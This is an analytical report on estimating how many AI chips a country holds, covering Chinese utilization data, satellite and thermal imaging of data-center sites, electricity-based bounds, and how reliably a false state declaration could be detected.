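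Nothing in these accounts supports reading the 80% as the share of halls that were empty. One of Chen's sources complained that everyone was selling GPUs and few people were buying, so many of the unused centers evidently had chips. The number has also changed meaning as it spread. By mid-2026 a JPMorgan report was citing an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centers might be idle, which would include ordinary ones. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an essay from a Chinese news site, objects to mixing different kinds of facility in this way. It lists five things that people in the industry call utilization, from the share of racks with equipment to the share of computing that earns money.

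Most of the other low figures measure use of installed equipment. In 2024, China's State Information Center put processor use on privately held servers below 5%, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), but that figure was for CPUs. A year later, Reuters reported utilization as low as 20% to 30% and more than 100 project cancellations in 2024, according to Developing Telecoms. In response, the government began a nationwide assessment and planned a network for selling surplus computing power, according to the Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025).

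虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports a similar figure, under 30%, from a manager at Tencent Cloud, who multiplied an efficiency factor of 0.6 (how fast the GPUs run) by a load factor of 0.5 (how fully they are used). Neither factor measures how many racks are empty, so an analyst who set o to 0.3 based on this figure would miss 70% of the chips in a full building.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that AI centers offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). The total offered is equivalent to only 434,000 chips available all year. To supply all of China's official AI computing capacity in mid-2025, about 789 exaflops (789 million trillion 16-bit operations a second), each of those chips would have had to be nearly twice as fast as an H100. The institute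 must have covered only part of the country's stock or counted availability more narrowly.

The official rack-filling rate measures occupancy. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports from a government press conference that 71.4% of capacity at China's computing facilities had equipment in it at the end of June 2026. The rate covers all computing, including ordinary servers, and could overstate occupancy by power if it counts all racks equally. For example, a country might have 900 ordinary racks of 5 kilowatts each, 75% of them filled, and 100 AI racks of 50 kilowatts each, 40% of them filled. About 72% of its racks would have equipment, but those racks would account for only 57% of its power capacity.

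Some new sites are reportedly much emptier. 虎嗅 describes a hall in western China, built for 100,000 domestic chips, with equipment in less than 20% of its racks. A smaller center in the west, with about 1,000 chips, had filled under half of its racks and used less than 30% of its installed servers' capacity. The data-center company Sinnet (光环新网) added a record 26,000 racks in 2025, and its overall rate was about 60%. Journalists picked these examples to illustrate a glut, so the figures can't give an average for new buildings.

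### From spare halls to waiting chips

By late 2026, some Chinese customers were instead short of finished data centers. An executive at the developer Envision told reporters that buyers in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had once accepted a 12-month construction schedule but were now asking for halls in two or three months. Each day of delay could leave computing equipment worth billions of yuan idle, and one project's contract imposed a penalty of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) a day, according to 金融界's *乌兰察布AI基建有多疯狂* (2026).

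The glut persisted elsewhere. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the underuse of less advanced chips to incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. By contrast, Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) rejects "China is empty" as a lazy assumption, but also reports high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. It attributes this partly to an industry that developed by renting space to many small customers.

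A shortage of chips can keep halls empty. 虎嗅 puts Chinese demand for domestic AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million or more and potential production at about 2.6 million. Its article also claims that over half of China's 500 AI centers stand vacant, but most of its evidence is about utilization rather than vacancy.

Signed contracts are an even worse guide to installed chips than finished halls. Ulanqab had commitments for 12.5 GW by June 2026 but only about 1.2 GW in operation, with utilization of around 66%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 虎嗅's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026). By November the city had signed contracts for more than 25 GW of IT capacity, Xinhua reported. The 66% is hard to use without a definition of utilization. If it means occupancy, the operating halls hold about 0.8 GW of equipment, but if it means load, they could be full.

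China's government may soon be able to tell these cases apart. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes an industry manager who wants separate rates for chips in racks, chips assigned to customers and chips doing useful work. By the end of July, a national monitoring platform covered 59% of the country's AI computing capacity, based on totals in 钛媒体's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). Its records could help check a declaration, but the declaring state would control them.

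### Finished halls without power in the United States

American data centers have more often stood empty for lack of electricity. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two such buildings in Santa Clara, California, one owned by Digital Realty and the other by Stack Infrastructure. Each has four floors and a planned IT load of 48 MW. The city's utility doesn't expect to finish the necessary $450 million upgrade until 2028. GovTech confirms that six years after work began, Digital Realty's building had a finished exterior but no equipment inside.

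An analyst who assumed full occupancy would have credited the two buildings with about 66,000 H100s. Both buildings did have some power. Stack offered 12 MW for immediate lease in its brochure, and Digital Realty said it was seeking the "remaining" power for its site. Even if a tenant had filled those 12 MW, Stack's building would have been only a quarter full.

Digital Realty spends 20% to 25% of a data center's construction cost on the shell. At its US average of $13.3 million per megawatt, the shell of a 48 MW building would cost $128 million to $160 million, though Silicon Valley costs more. The company can therefore build the shell early to secure its place and delay most of the spending. Missing cooling equipment or generators would reveal that a building is still a shell. A lease might not, because tenants can sign before a building is ready for chips. According to the property firm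 CBRE, they had already committed to 74.3% of the US capacity under construction.

Two buildings can't show how common the problem is. Over six months of widely reported delays, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation. This suggests that delays like Santa Clara's had little effect on the total beyond what the company already expected, although the forecast itself could be wrong.

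### Chips in storage

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was power, and that it lacked "warm shells," meaning buildings ready for chips. In the fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he said that a company that can't build fast enough near power "may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory." TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* presents his remarks as an admission that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in, although the quotation is conditional. Nadella went on to call this situation "my problem today," so Microsoft probably had some chips in storage, but he gave no number.

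Even without unusual delays, the number of chips worldwide that have been sold but are not yet operating could be large. With Epoch AI's one-quarter lag between sale and operation, and its forecast that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about 1.5 million would be in transit, storage or testing at any time.

Every method based on power or heat misses chips in storage, and those chips take up little space. If each boxed server took up a square meter and the boxes were stacked two high, the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 H100s would need about 6,250 square meters, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

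Stored chips can make an accurate declaration look false. If a state declared 400,000 chips and had 100,000 of them in warehouses, its data centers would draw too little power for the declared total, just as they would if the state had inflated it. The state could resolve this by declaring the stored chips separately and letting inspectors count them. If it left them off the declaration, only sales and shipping records, an informant or a search of the warehouses would be likely to expose them.

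### What thermal images show

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so they are useful for spotting a complete building that isn't running, which is the state most easily missed in ordinary images. With 3.5-meter pixels, analysts can compare rows of large cooling units but often can't isolate a single chiller, which may be narrower than a pixel. If a fan 10°C warmer than its surroundings fills a third of a pixel, the whole pixel appears only about 3°C warmer.

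Drones fly much lower and can image individual cooling units. On March 9, 2026, SynMax found the cooling units at Vineland, New Jersey, cold. At the time, an industry database listed the site's first two 50 MW buildings as operational, one since October 2025 and the other since February 2026, but the second was still a steel frame. At a peak PUE of 1.2, relying on the database would have added about 40,000 B200s to a national estimate.

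An ordinary photograph is enough to show the steel frame. The finding that the other building was cold is less certain because it depends on one flight by a company that sells such surveys, and SynMax published no meter readings. It also conflicts with SemiAnalysis' estimate, based on the chillers, that about 25 MW was running by December. If 25 MW of computers had been running on the day of the flight, their heat would have had to leave the building.

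The satellite evidence from Rockdale, Texas, is weaker. SatVu doesn't compare its image of the bitcoin mine there with the mine's power readings, and it calls the activity "near-real-time" without dating the image. SatVu published the image three months before launching HotSat-2, so it must have come from an earlier sensor.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises scenes covering 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus, and continuous monitoring "regardless of weather." The second claim is too strong, because clouds block thermal infrared and a satellite can image a site only when it passes over. Sunlight also warms roofs and idle equipment, so a clear night is usually the best time to look.

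Even in perfect weather, a thermal image can mislead because of when it was taken. A cryptocurrency mine that has shut down for an hour because electricity is expensive looks dormant, and so might an AI hall during a long stoppage. Warm coolers don't prove that there are chips inside, because engineers test new halls with load banks, which are large electric heaters that take the place of servers. A state that wanted to inflate its declared capacity could leave the heaters on, and both the electricity meter and the thermal camera would record what looked like a working hall. Running 10 MW of heaters for a year would cost about $7 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with $260 million for the computing equipment the heaters would stand in for.

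Neither SatVu nor SynMax gives a tested conversion from temperature to megawatts, or an error rate for telling active halls from idle ones. Temperature alone isn't enough for the conversion, because the heat a cooler removes also depends on how much air it moves. A chiller that warms 140 cubic meters of air a second by 10°C removes about 1.7 MW. If it warmed half as much air by the same amount, it would remove half as much heat, but a camera might record nearly the same temperature. Until someone tests a conversion against meters at several sites, an analyst should use thermal images to decide whether a hall is running and estimate its megawatts from other records.

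### Occupancy by age of site

The evidence doesn't support a range of occupancy for each age of site. The closest substitute is the time Dominion Energy's customers typically take to reach full load. If their load grew evenly over that time, a two-year-old site would be 40% to 67% full for a cloud company and 29% to 40% full for a colocation company. But those figures describe electrical load, and AI companies can fill buildings much faster, as xAI did when it put 100,000 GPUs into its first Colossus building within months. Digital Realty's building in Santa Clara, by contrast, had no GPUs after six years.

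China's 71.4% is a reasonable starting point for the country's computing facilities as a whole, but not for its AI halls or for any single building. For a new site without internal records, an analyst has to allow for anything from 0 to 100%. Meter readings narrow that range far more than the building's age does. If the 100 MW building reached a peak of 75 MW at a PUE of 1.4 after the load banks were removed, it must have been at least three quarters full.

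## China as a national case

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 70%. An agreement to limit AI chips would need a way to check China's declaration. But outsiders can seldom look up a Chinese site's generators or cooling towers in a permit, the way they can for sites in Virginia or Nebraska. They have to use electricity statistics, official computing totals, investment approvals, tenders, company statements and satellite images.

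Government policy narrows the area to search. In February 2022, China launched a program called Eastern Data, Western Compute to move computing toward inland regions with plentiful renewable energy and cooler weather. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps the program's ten data-center clusters, which include Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Zhangjiakou in Hebei. The government wanted developers to put 60% of new computing capacity in the program's hubs, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP. Images of these areas should therefore show much of what China is adding, though the government could build a site elsewhere if it wanted to hide it.

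### What an exaflop means

China measures its computing stock in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second), but the official figures don't all refer to the same kind of operation. The 2025 target, which Hanso gives in 32-bit operations, was 300 exaflops, including 105 for AI. Tao reports that China's AI computing reached 788 exaflops by June 2025, but in 16-bit operations. Strider and SCSP convert from 32 bits to 16 by doubling, but the ratio can be far larger for AI chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 19.5 trillion 32-bit ones, a ratio of 16. Dividing 788 by 105 therefore doesn't show how far China exceeded its target.

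The number of chips needed for an exaflop also depends heavily on the model. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 1,000 H100s, 1,300 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 6,800 H20s. The total of 2,450 exaflops that 钛媒体 reported for the end of July 2026 could therefore come from 2.5 million H100s or nearly 17 million H20s.

It is hard to explain the growth in the totals by new chips alone. A reader of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which is twice the June figure and 50% more than IDC had projected. The 800 exaflops added since June would equal about 810,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever supplied were equivalent to only about 904,000 H100s. China also acquired foreign chips in those months, but part of the rise probably came from counting more facilities or using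 a looser definition.

### From image to chip count at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The table shows how Epoch AI and Cottier and Bye estimate the number of chips from satellite images.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the AI buildings | Cooling equipment in images | Four buildings, in the West and South zones |
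| Estimate their IT capacity | Cooling model | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of 76% | 216 MW |
| Leave out the building not yet running | Images and a local government notice | 170 MW |
| Choose the chip type | Opening dates and Huawei's earlier chip sales | Mostly Ascend 910C |
| Divide by power per chip | About 1.56 kW per 910C | 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Convert to H100e | About 0.76 per 910C | 81,000 H100e |

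The first step depends on the density of the cooling equipment. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no visible cooling. Roofs in the South zone had many more towers and chillers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. This test would miss AI servers that Huawei had spread thinly among ordinary racks in the North zone.

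Epoch AI looked for vapor above the cooling towers and colored "ghosts" around the fans to decide which buildings were running. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, when a turning blade is in a different place. These signs are good evidence that the cooling is on, but not of how many servers it is cooling.

The 76% is a reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, a district that contains other data centers. If Huawei had completely filled the three operating AI buildings, they would have 224 MW of equipment and about 107,000 H100e. Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, nearly twice as much as Building 4 in the same zone, so a mistake about its cooling equipment would affect the estimate more than a mistake about any other building's.

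Chip availability was an input to the estimate. Epoch AI dated each building's opening and assumed that Huawei had filled the building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This meant a mix of 910Cs and 910Bs for the first building and only 910Cs for the others. Cottier and Bye find the total plausible because it is about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. This check could have exposed an impossible count, such as more 910Cs than Huawei had made. But it can't confirm that the sales data are right, because the chip mix came from the same data.

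Power per chip is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales* gives about 559 kilowatts for Huawei's 384-chip system, or 1.46 kilowatts per 910C, while the 1.56 figure is based on 600 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which also assumes 910Cs, lists 123,000 H100e on 221 MW for another campus in Inner Mongolia. That works out to 1.37 kilowatts per 910C. At 1.37 kilowatts, Horinger's power would support about 120,000 910Cs instead of 105,000.

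Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a fourfold spread for one of the most closely studied sites in China. The range is still narrow enough for their main comparison, because the central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and even the top of the range is 13%.

For the next building, Epoch AI instead estimated power from the number of chips. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, so Epoch AI assumed that many Ascend 950DTs and multiplied by 76%. The increase it projects for that building, from 216 to 351 MW, is therefore based on the reported number of chips and can't be used to confirm that number.

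### Similar power at Zhangbei

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's site in Hebei has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e, 40% of Horinger's capacity. The capacity is lower because the estimate assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, which has 15% of the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei, nearly twice the estimated number of chips at Horinger.

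These figures imply 0.79 kilowatts per H20, much less than the 1.11 kilowatts estimated earlier. At 1.11 kilowatts, the site would have about 152,000 chips.

Half of the estimated power also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that an upgrade would be finished by January 3, 2026. In September 2025, Epoch AI saw new chillers on Buildings 1 to 3 and a large substation connected to transmission lines, and it estimated 85 MW. By late December, Buildings 4 to 6 had chillers too, but snow lay in some of the fan openings on Buildings 4 and 5. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it. The snow doesn't prove that the buildings were empty, since a site needs fewer chillers in a Hebei winter. Epoch AI doubled its estimate from January 3, and its page from July lists no image later than December.

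The chip type is also uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia sold the H20 in China only until April 2025. To fill Buildings 4 to 6 with H20s, Alibaba would have needed to store about 107,000 of them for months or move them from other sites. It could instead have used chips from its subsidiary T-Head, which ChinaTalk estimates has sold 470,000. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* reports that Alibaba has operated a large facility in Zhangbei County since 2016, so some of the power may go to ordinary servers.

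### Planned Nvidia clusters in Xinjiang

Chinese records sometimes name the chips directly, so there is no need to convert from megawatts. In July 2025, Andy Lin, Mackenzie Hawkins and other Bloomberg reporters found plans to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips in China's western deserts. They had analyzed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to TheFly's *Chinese firms look to install over 115,000 Nvidia AI chips, Bloomberg says*. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* identifies the chips as H100s and H200s and reports that about 80,500 of them are planned for one site.

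The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that reporters also confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Its headline overstates the evidence, because approvals and tenders show only what companies intend to install. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that US export controls barred the sale of these chips to China at the time, and that US officials doubted the companies could get so many. ChinaTalk cites a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, so the Xinjiang plans would have needed the equivalent of more than four fifths of that year's smuggled chips.

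Satellite images could test part of the plan. At 1.45 kilowatts each, 80,500 H100s need 117 MW of IT power, and a cooling plant for that load should be visible. If the plant never appeared, the chips couldn't be running there at full power. An analyst who found the plant would still have to determine whether the halls held H100s or something else. The table shows how much the type of chip matters at about 170 MW.

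| Site | IT power | Chips | Capacity | Basis for the chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei | 169 MW | 213,000 H20s | 32,000 H100e | Assumption |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 105,000 910Cs, 8,000 910Bs | 81,000 H100e | Opening dates and chip sales |
| Xinjiang plans | 167 MW, from the chip count | 115,000 H100s and H200s | 115,000 H100e | Approvals, tenders and filings |

### Which sites count as AI data centers?

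Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two were abroad, in Indonesia and the Philippines. They selected sites that Chinese sources called an "intelligence computing center" (智算中心) or a "supercomputing center" (超算中心), and that authoritative Chinese sources described as serving deep learning, machine learning or similar work. This method is practical for a large survey, but it depends on what people call a site. It could include supercomputers with few AI chips and miss a cloud company's AI halls. It would also miss secret sites, because they would have neither label.

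The count includes more than 350 exaflops at operating centers with a capacity figure. That is less than half of the official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, three months after the count's cutoff. The true coverage may be lower still, because the count includes the full planned capacity of partly open centers, and it wasn't always clear whether a figure was 16-bit or 32-bit.

Epoch AI starts from news, images, company announcements and earlier research, then examines each site. Its *AI data centers* reports covering 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. For China, Cottier and Bye describe a broad search across the main hubs and a closer review of the largest candidates. They thought only VNET's Ulanqab campus and Huawei's Wuhu site were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although Epoch AI had just cut its estimate for Wuhu to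 53,000 H100e.

Horinger, Zhangbei, Wuhu and the VNET campus add up to 289,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production total about 1.8 million, so these four large sites would account for only 16% of the chips in the country. The sum of known sites therefore still falls far short of a national count.

### The national energy route

The newest national electricity figure comes from *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release by China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局). "Internet data services" used 89.2 TWh from January to October 2026, up 40.8% from a year earlier and equal to 1% of the country's electricity use. The load averaged 12.2 GW over those ten months and 13.3 GW in October.

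This statistical class does not correspond exactly to data centers. Xinhua reported that the class used 55.1% more electricity in the first nine months of 2026 in the five provinces that China Southern Power Grid serves, but several hundred data centers that the company monitors used only 26.8% more. The difference may be because newer sites outside the monitored group grew faster, or because the company moved existing customers into the class. Data centers that banks and telephone companies run for themselves may fall into other classes.

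Local figures can be easier to interpret. Data centers in Gui'an, one of the ten clusters, used 3.367 TWh in the same ten months, up 41%, according to *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026), a report by 央视网, the state broadcaster's website. Their average load therefore grew by about 135 MW. If all of that growth powered 910Cs, with a PUE of 1.2 and a load factor of 0.7, the data centers would have added about 103,000 chips.

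央视网 also reports that 98% of the computing capacity in Guizhou, the surrounding province, is for AI. Setting s to 0.98 would be a mistake, because accelerators do far more operations per watt than ordinary servers. Suppose 910Cs do 500 trillion operations a second per kilowatt and ordinary servers do 10 trillion. Accelerators could then provide 98% of the operations while drawing only half the power.

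The table applies the energy formula to the national load of 12.2 GW.

| | Low count | Middle | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Accelerator share, s | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Load factor, u | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Power per chip, p | 1.56 kW | 1.09 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Chips | 1.3 million | 4.6 million | 14.7 million |

The middle share is close to the world average implied by Gartner's forecast, and the other two are guesses. The low load factor allows for the underused centers that The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* and others describe. The four values are unlikely to all err in the same direction, but the choice of s alone changes the count threefold. Setting s and PUE to 1 instead of guessing them, with the same low values of u and p, gives a ceiling of about 31 million chips, which is too loose to be useful.

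ChinaTalk's estimate offers a comparison that uses no electricity data. It gives a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but about a million of these are chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Chinese meters can't record. If the chips smuggled in 2025 were all B200s, the 1.8 million H100e inside China correspond to about 4.7 million physical chips, including 1.5 million H20s. They would draw roughly 5.1 GW of IT power at their ratings. (The middle value of p in the table is the average for this mix.)

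Most of those chips were sold by the end of 2025, so they should have been running for much of the period that the electricity figure covers. At a load factor of 0.7, they would have drawn 3.6 GW on average, which is 41% of the country's IT load if the PUE is 1.4. That share is believable, so the electricity figure is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate. But it would also be consistent with a stock 50% smaller, which would account for 20% of the IT load, or 50% larger, which would account for 61%.

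## How tight the national bounds are

For China, combining the lowest or highest guess for every value gave a range of 1.3 to 14.7 million chips. If the errors in those values are independent, an analyst can justify a much narrower range.

### A hypothetical country that uses 60 TWh

Take a hypothetical country whose data centers use 60 TWh of electricity a year, a little under a third of the US total for 2024. An analyst knows E exactly but has only a range for each of the other four values:

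| Unknown | Range | Middle | Within a factor of | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator share, s | 15–35% | 23% | 1.53 | 74% |
| Power per chip, p | 1.45–2.1 kW | 1.74 kW | 1.20 | 14% |
| Load factor, u | 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 8% |
| PUE | 1.15–1.4 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 4% |

Dividing 60 TWh by 8,760 hours gives an average load of 6,849 MW. The extreme combinations are then

lowest count = 6,849,000 kW × 0.15 / (1.4 × 0.8 × 2.1 kW) = 0.44 million

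highest count = 6,849,000 kW × 0.35 / (1.15 × 0.6 × 1.45 kW) = 2.4 million

A more realistic range treats each row of the table as an 80% interval, meaning there is one chance in five that the true value lies outside it. The formula multiplies and divides the unknowns, so their errors add up once the analyst takes logarithms. The half-width of each range is half the natural logarithm of its top divided by its bottom. For s, that is half of ln(0.35 / 0.15), or 0.424. The other half-widths are 0.185 for p, 0.144 for u and 0.098 for PUE. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

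√(0.424² + 0.185² + 0.144² + 0.098²) = 0.494

A logarithm of 0.494 corresponds to a factor of 1.64. The middle values give 1.02 million chips, so the 80% range runs from 0.62 to about 1.7 million.

The accelerator share, s, contributes most to the combined uncertainty because squaring the errors gives the largest one more weight. Knowing the other three values perfectly would reduce the combined factor only from 1.64 to 1.53, while halving the half-width for s, to a range of about 19% to 28%, would reduce it to 1.39. Better national electricity statistics would barely help. Estimates of US consumption for 2023 ranged from about 150 to 200 TWh, and an error of that size in E would raise the combined factor only from 1.64 to 1.67.

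Some of the errors may not be independent. An analyst who believed reports of a glut of AI halls might set s too high and u too low, and both mistakes raise the count. Other errors partly cancel each other. The newest chips draw more power and tend to be in buildings with a low PUE, so an analyst who underestimated how new a country's chips were would probably set p too low and PUE too high.

Computing capacity is slightly harder to estimate than the number of chips. If the accelerators could be anything from H100s to B200s in GB200 racks, each megawatt provides between 690 and 1,210 H100e. The same method gives 0.95 to 2.8 million H100e, a factor of 1.71 on either side of the geometric mean.

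### Adding up the sites

Outsiders might also have found 50 AI data centers in this country, each with an estimated 30 MW of IT power. If the buildings are full, the total of 1.5 GW corresponds to about 860,000 chips at the middle value of p.

Estimates for single sites are usually within a factor of 1.4, a logarithm of 0.34. Independent errors on 50 equal sites partly cancel, and the error of the average falls by the square root of 50, to 0.048, or about 5%. Real sites differ greatly in size, so fewer of them effectively contribute to the average. The effective number is

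(sum of the sites' power)² / (sum of the squares of each site's power)

Epoch AI now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, and the five largest account for 4.4 GW. Because those five are so large, independent errors would cancel only as well as they would across 45 equal sites, even if the other 94 were all the same size. That would still reduce an error of a factor of 1.4 at each site to about 5% in the total.

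An error that affects every site the same way doesn't shrink as more sites are added. If an analyst worked from facility power and assumed a peak PUE of 1.4 when the true value was 1.2, the total would be 14% too low, whether it covered one site or 50. Assuming full buildings when occupancy was really 76% would make the total 32% too high. Applying the table's range for p to the estimate of 860,000 chips gives 710,000 to 1.04 million, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the chip mix.

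Sites that nobody has found add more uncertainty than any of these errors. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The capacity outside the database could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.3 times the capacity inside it. Even with perfect measurements of every listed site, the upper bound on the world total would be 2.6 times the lower bound.

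The database began in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of world capacity. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44% coverage. Progress may now be slowing, as about a dozen more sites have raised coverage only to 46%, presumably because world capacity was growing too. Epoch AI mostly looks for large sites that began operating in 2024 or later. The older sites it leaves out tend to have older, slower chips, so the database probably covers less than 46% of the world's chips by number.

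The 46% also depends on sales data, because Epoch AI compares the capacity at the sites it covers with its estimate of all the chips sold. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, that estimate includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed, and it doesn't subtract retired ones. Both make the coverage of installed chips look too low. The estimate also leaves out the smaller chip makers, which makes coverage look too high.

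Sales estimates also have shared errors. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices, so a wrong price affects the count of every chip of that type. Its model estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive put the figures at 4 million and 3 million, excluding China. The total number of chips is only 2% too low because the two errors nearly cancel. But each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the total capacity is 7% too low.

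Using such a coverage figure to scale up the known sites is as circular as taking s from chip shipments, because the result would equal the sales estimate however many sites the satellites had found. Without sales data, the known sites give only a lower bound on national capacity.

### Using the two routes together

The site list and the electricity total can still constrain each other. At a load factor of 0.69, the 1.5 GW of known AI equipment draws an average of 1,040 MW. At a PUE of 1.27, all the country's computing equipment averages about 5,400 MW. The accelerators' share of IT power, s, must therefore be at least 19%, which rules out the bottom of its assumed range. With s between 19% and 35%, the calculation gives 0.77 to 1.7 million chips, or a factor of 1.49 either way instead of 1.64.

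The electricity total also limits how much accelerator capacity the search for sites could have missed. If s is at most 35%, accelerators at unknown sites draw no more than about 850 MW on average, enough to power about 700,000 chips at the middle values of p and u. This limit is loose, but it could not be derived from a list of known sites or from satellite images.

The CIA used a similar pair of methods for Soviet nuclear plants. Charles Reeves traced power lines to calculate megawatts, while economists estimated the kilowatt-hours each region generated and subtracted ordinary consumption. Lowenhaupt recalls that managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever produce reliable estimates. The methods drew on largely different evidence, so agreement between them would have been informative.

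Averaging two independent estimates, each within a factor of 1.64, would give a result within a factor of 1.42. But if the two shared a source, as they would if one took s from chip shipments and the other took coverage from chip sales, the average would be no more certain than either one. The overlap can be hard to spot. Epoch AI infers the chips at many sites from its data on who owns which chips, but its figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centers. It says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to avoid circular reasoning.

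Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) shows how two partly overlapping estimates can be combined. It estimates how much computing capacity smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025:

| Evidence | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legitimate supply chains | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips resold on China's gray market | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
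| Both combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The separate intervals span factors of 9 and 10, and the combined interval spans a factor of 5.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both kinds of evidence. For example, servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be among those in a later US indictment of Supermicro employees. Epoch AI doesn't count these chips twice, because it averages the two estimates instead of adding them. But the combined interval is too narrow to the extent that the estimates share evidence.

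The same study splits 2025 into three periods and gives all three a shared random error. Independent errors would have partly canceled in the sum, making the total for 2025 look more certain than it was. The same precaution would also suit a national chip count added up from provinces or companies.

### Would a false declaration show?

Suppose the hypothetical country declares 1.0 million chips but has 1.3 million. The range estimated from its electricity use, 0.62 to 1.7 million, includes both numbers. The 300,000 undeclared chips use about 4 TWh a year, or 7% of the total. The records include that electricity, but the state could account for it by saying that accelerators use 22% of IT power when the true share is 29%. Other governments couldn't disprove this if they knew only that s is between 15% and 35%.

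The other parties' chance of catching the omission depends on how often they are willing to accuse an honest state. If they accept a 10% risk of a false accusation, they should challenge the declaration only when their estimate is more than 1.64 times as high, or above 1.64 million chips. If the state has 1.3 million chips, their estimate would exceed that threshold about 27% of the time. The chance rises to 50% if the state has 1.64 million chips, and to 90% if it has 1.64² million, or about 2.7 million. The other parties could therefore use electricity totals to reliably catch only a state that had hidden more than 60% of its chips. An inflated declaration would be just as hard to catch. If a state declared 1.0 million chips, it would have to hold fewer than about 370,000 for the other parties to have a 90% chance of noticing.

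The national total has one advantage over a search for sites, because it doesn't depend on how the state divides the hidden chips. Sixty clusters of 5,000 chips might be too small for a satellite search to find reliably, but they would use as much electricity as one campus of 300,000. The advantage is lost if the hidden clusters run on generators that are missing from the electricity records.

### What better access would add

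The next table shows how the test improves with more access. The probabilities in the table assume that errors are lognormal and that the other parties still accept a 10% risk of accusing an honest state.

| Evidence, in addition to the electricity total | Estimate within a factor of | Chance of catching 300,000 undeclared chips | True stock needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 27% | 2.7 million |
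| Verified chip mix | 1.59 | 29% | 2.5 million |
| Visits to 100 random buildings | 1.28 | 54% | 1.6 million |
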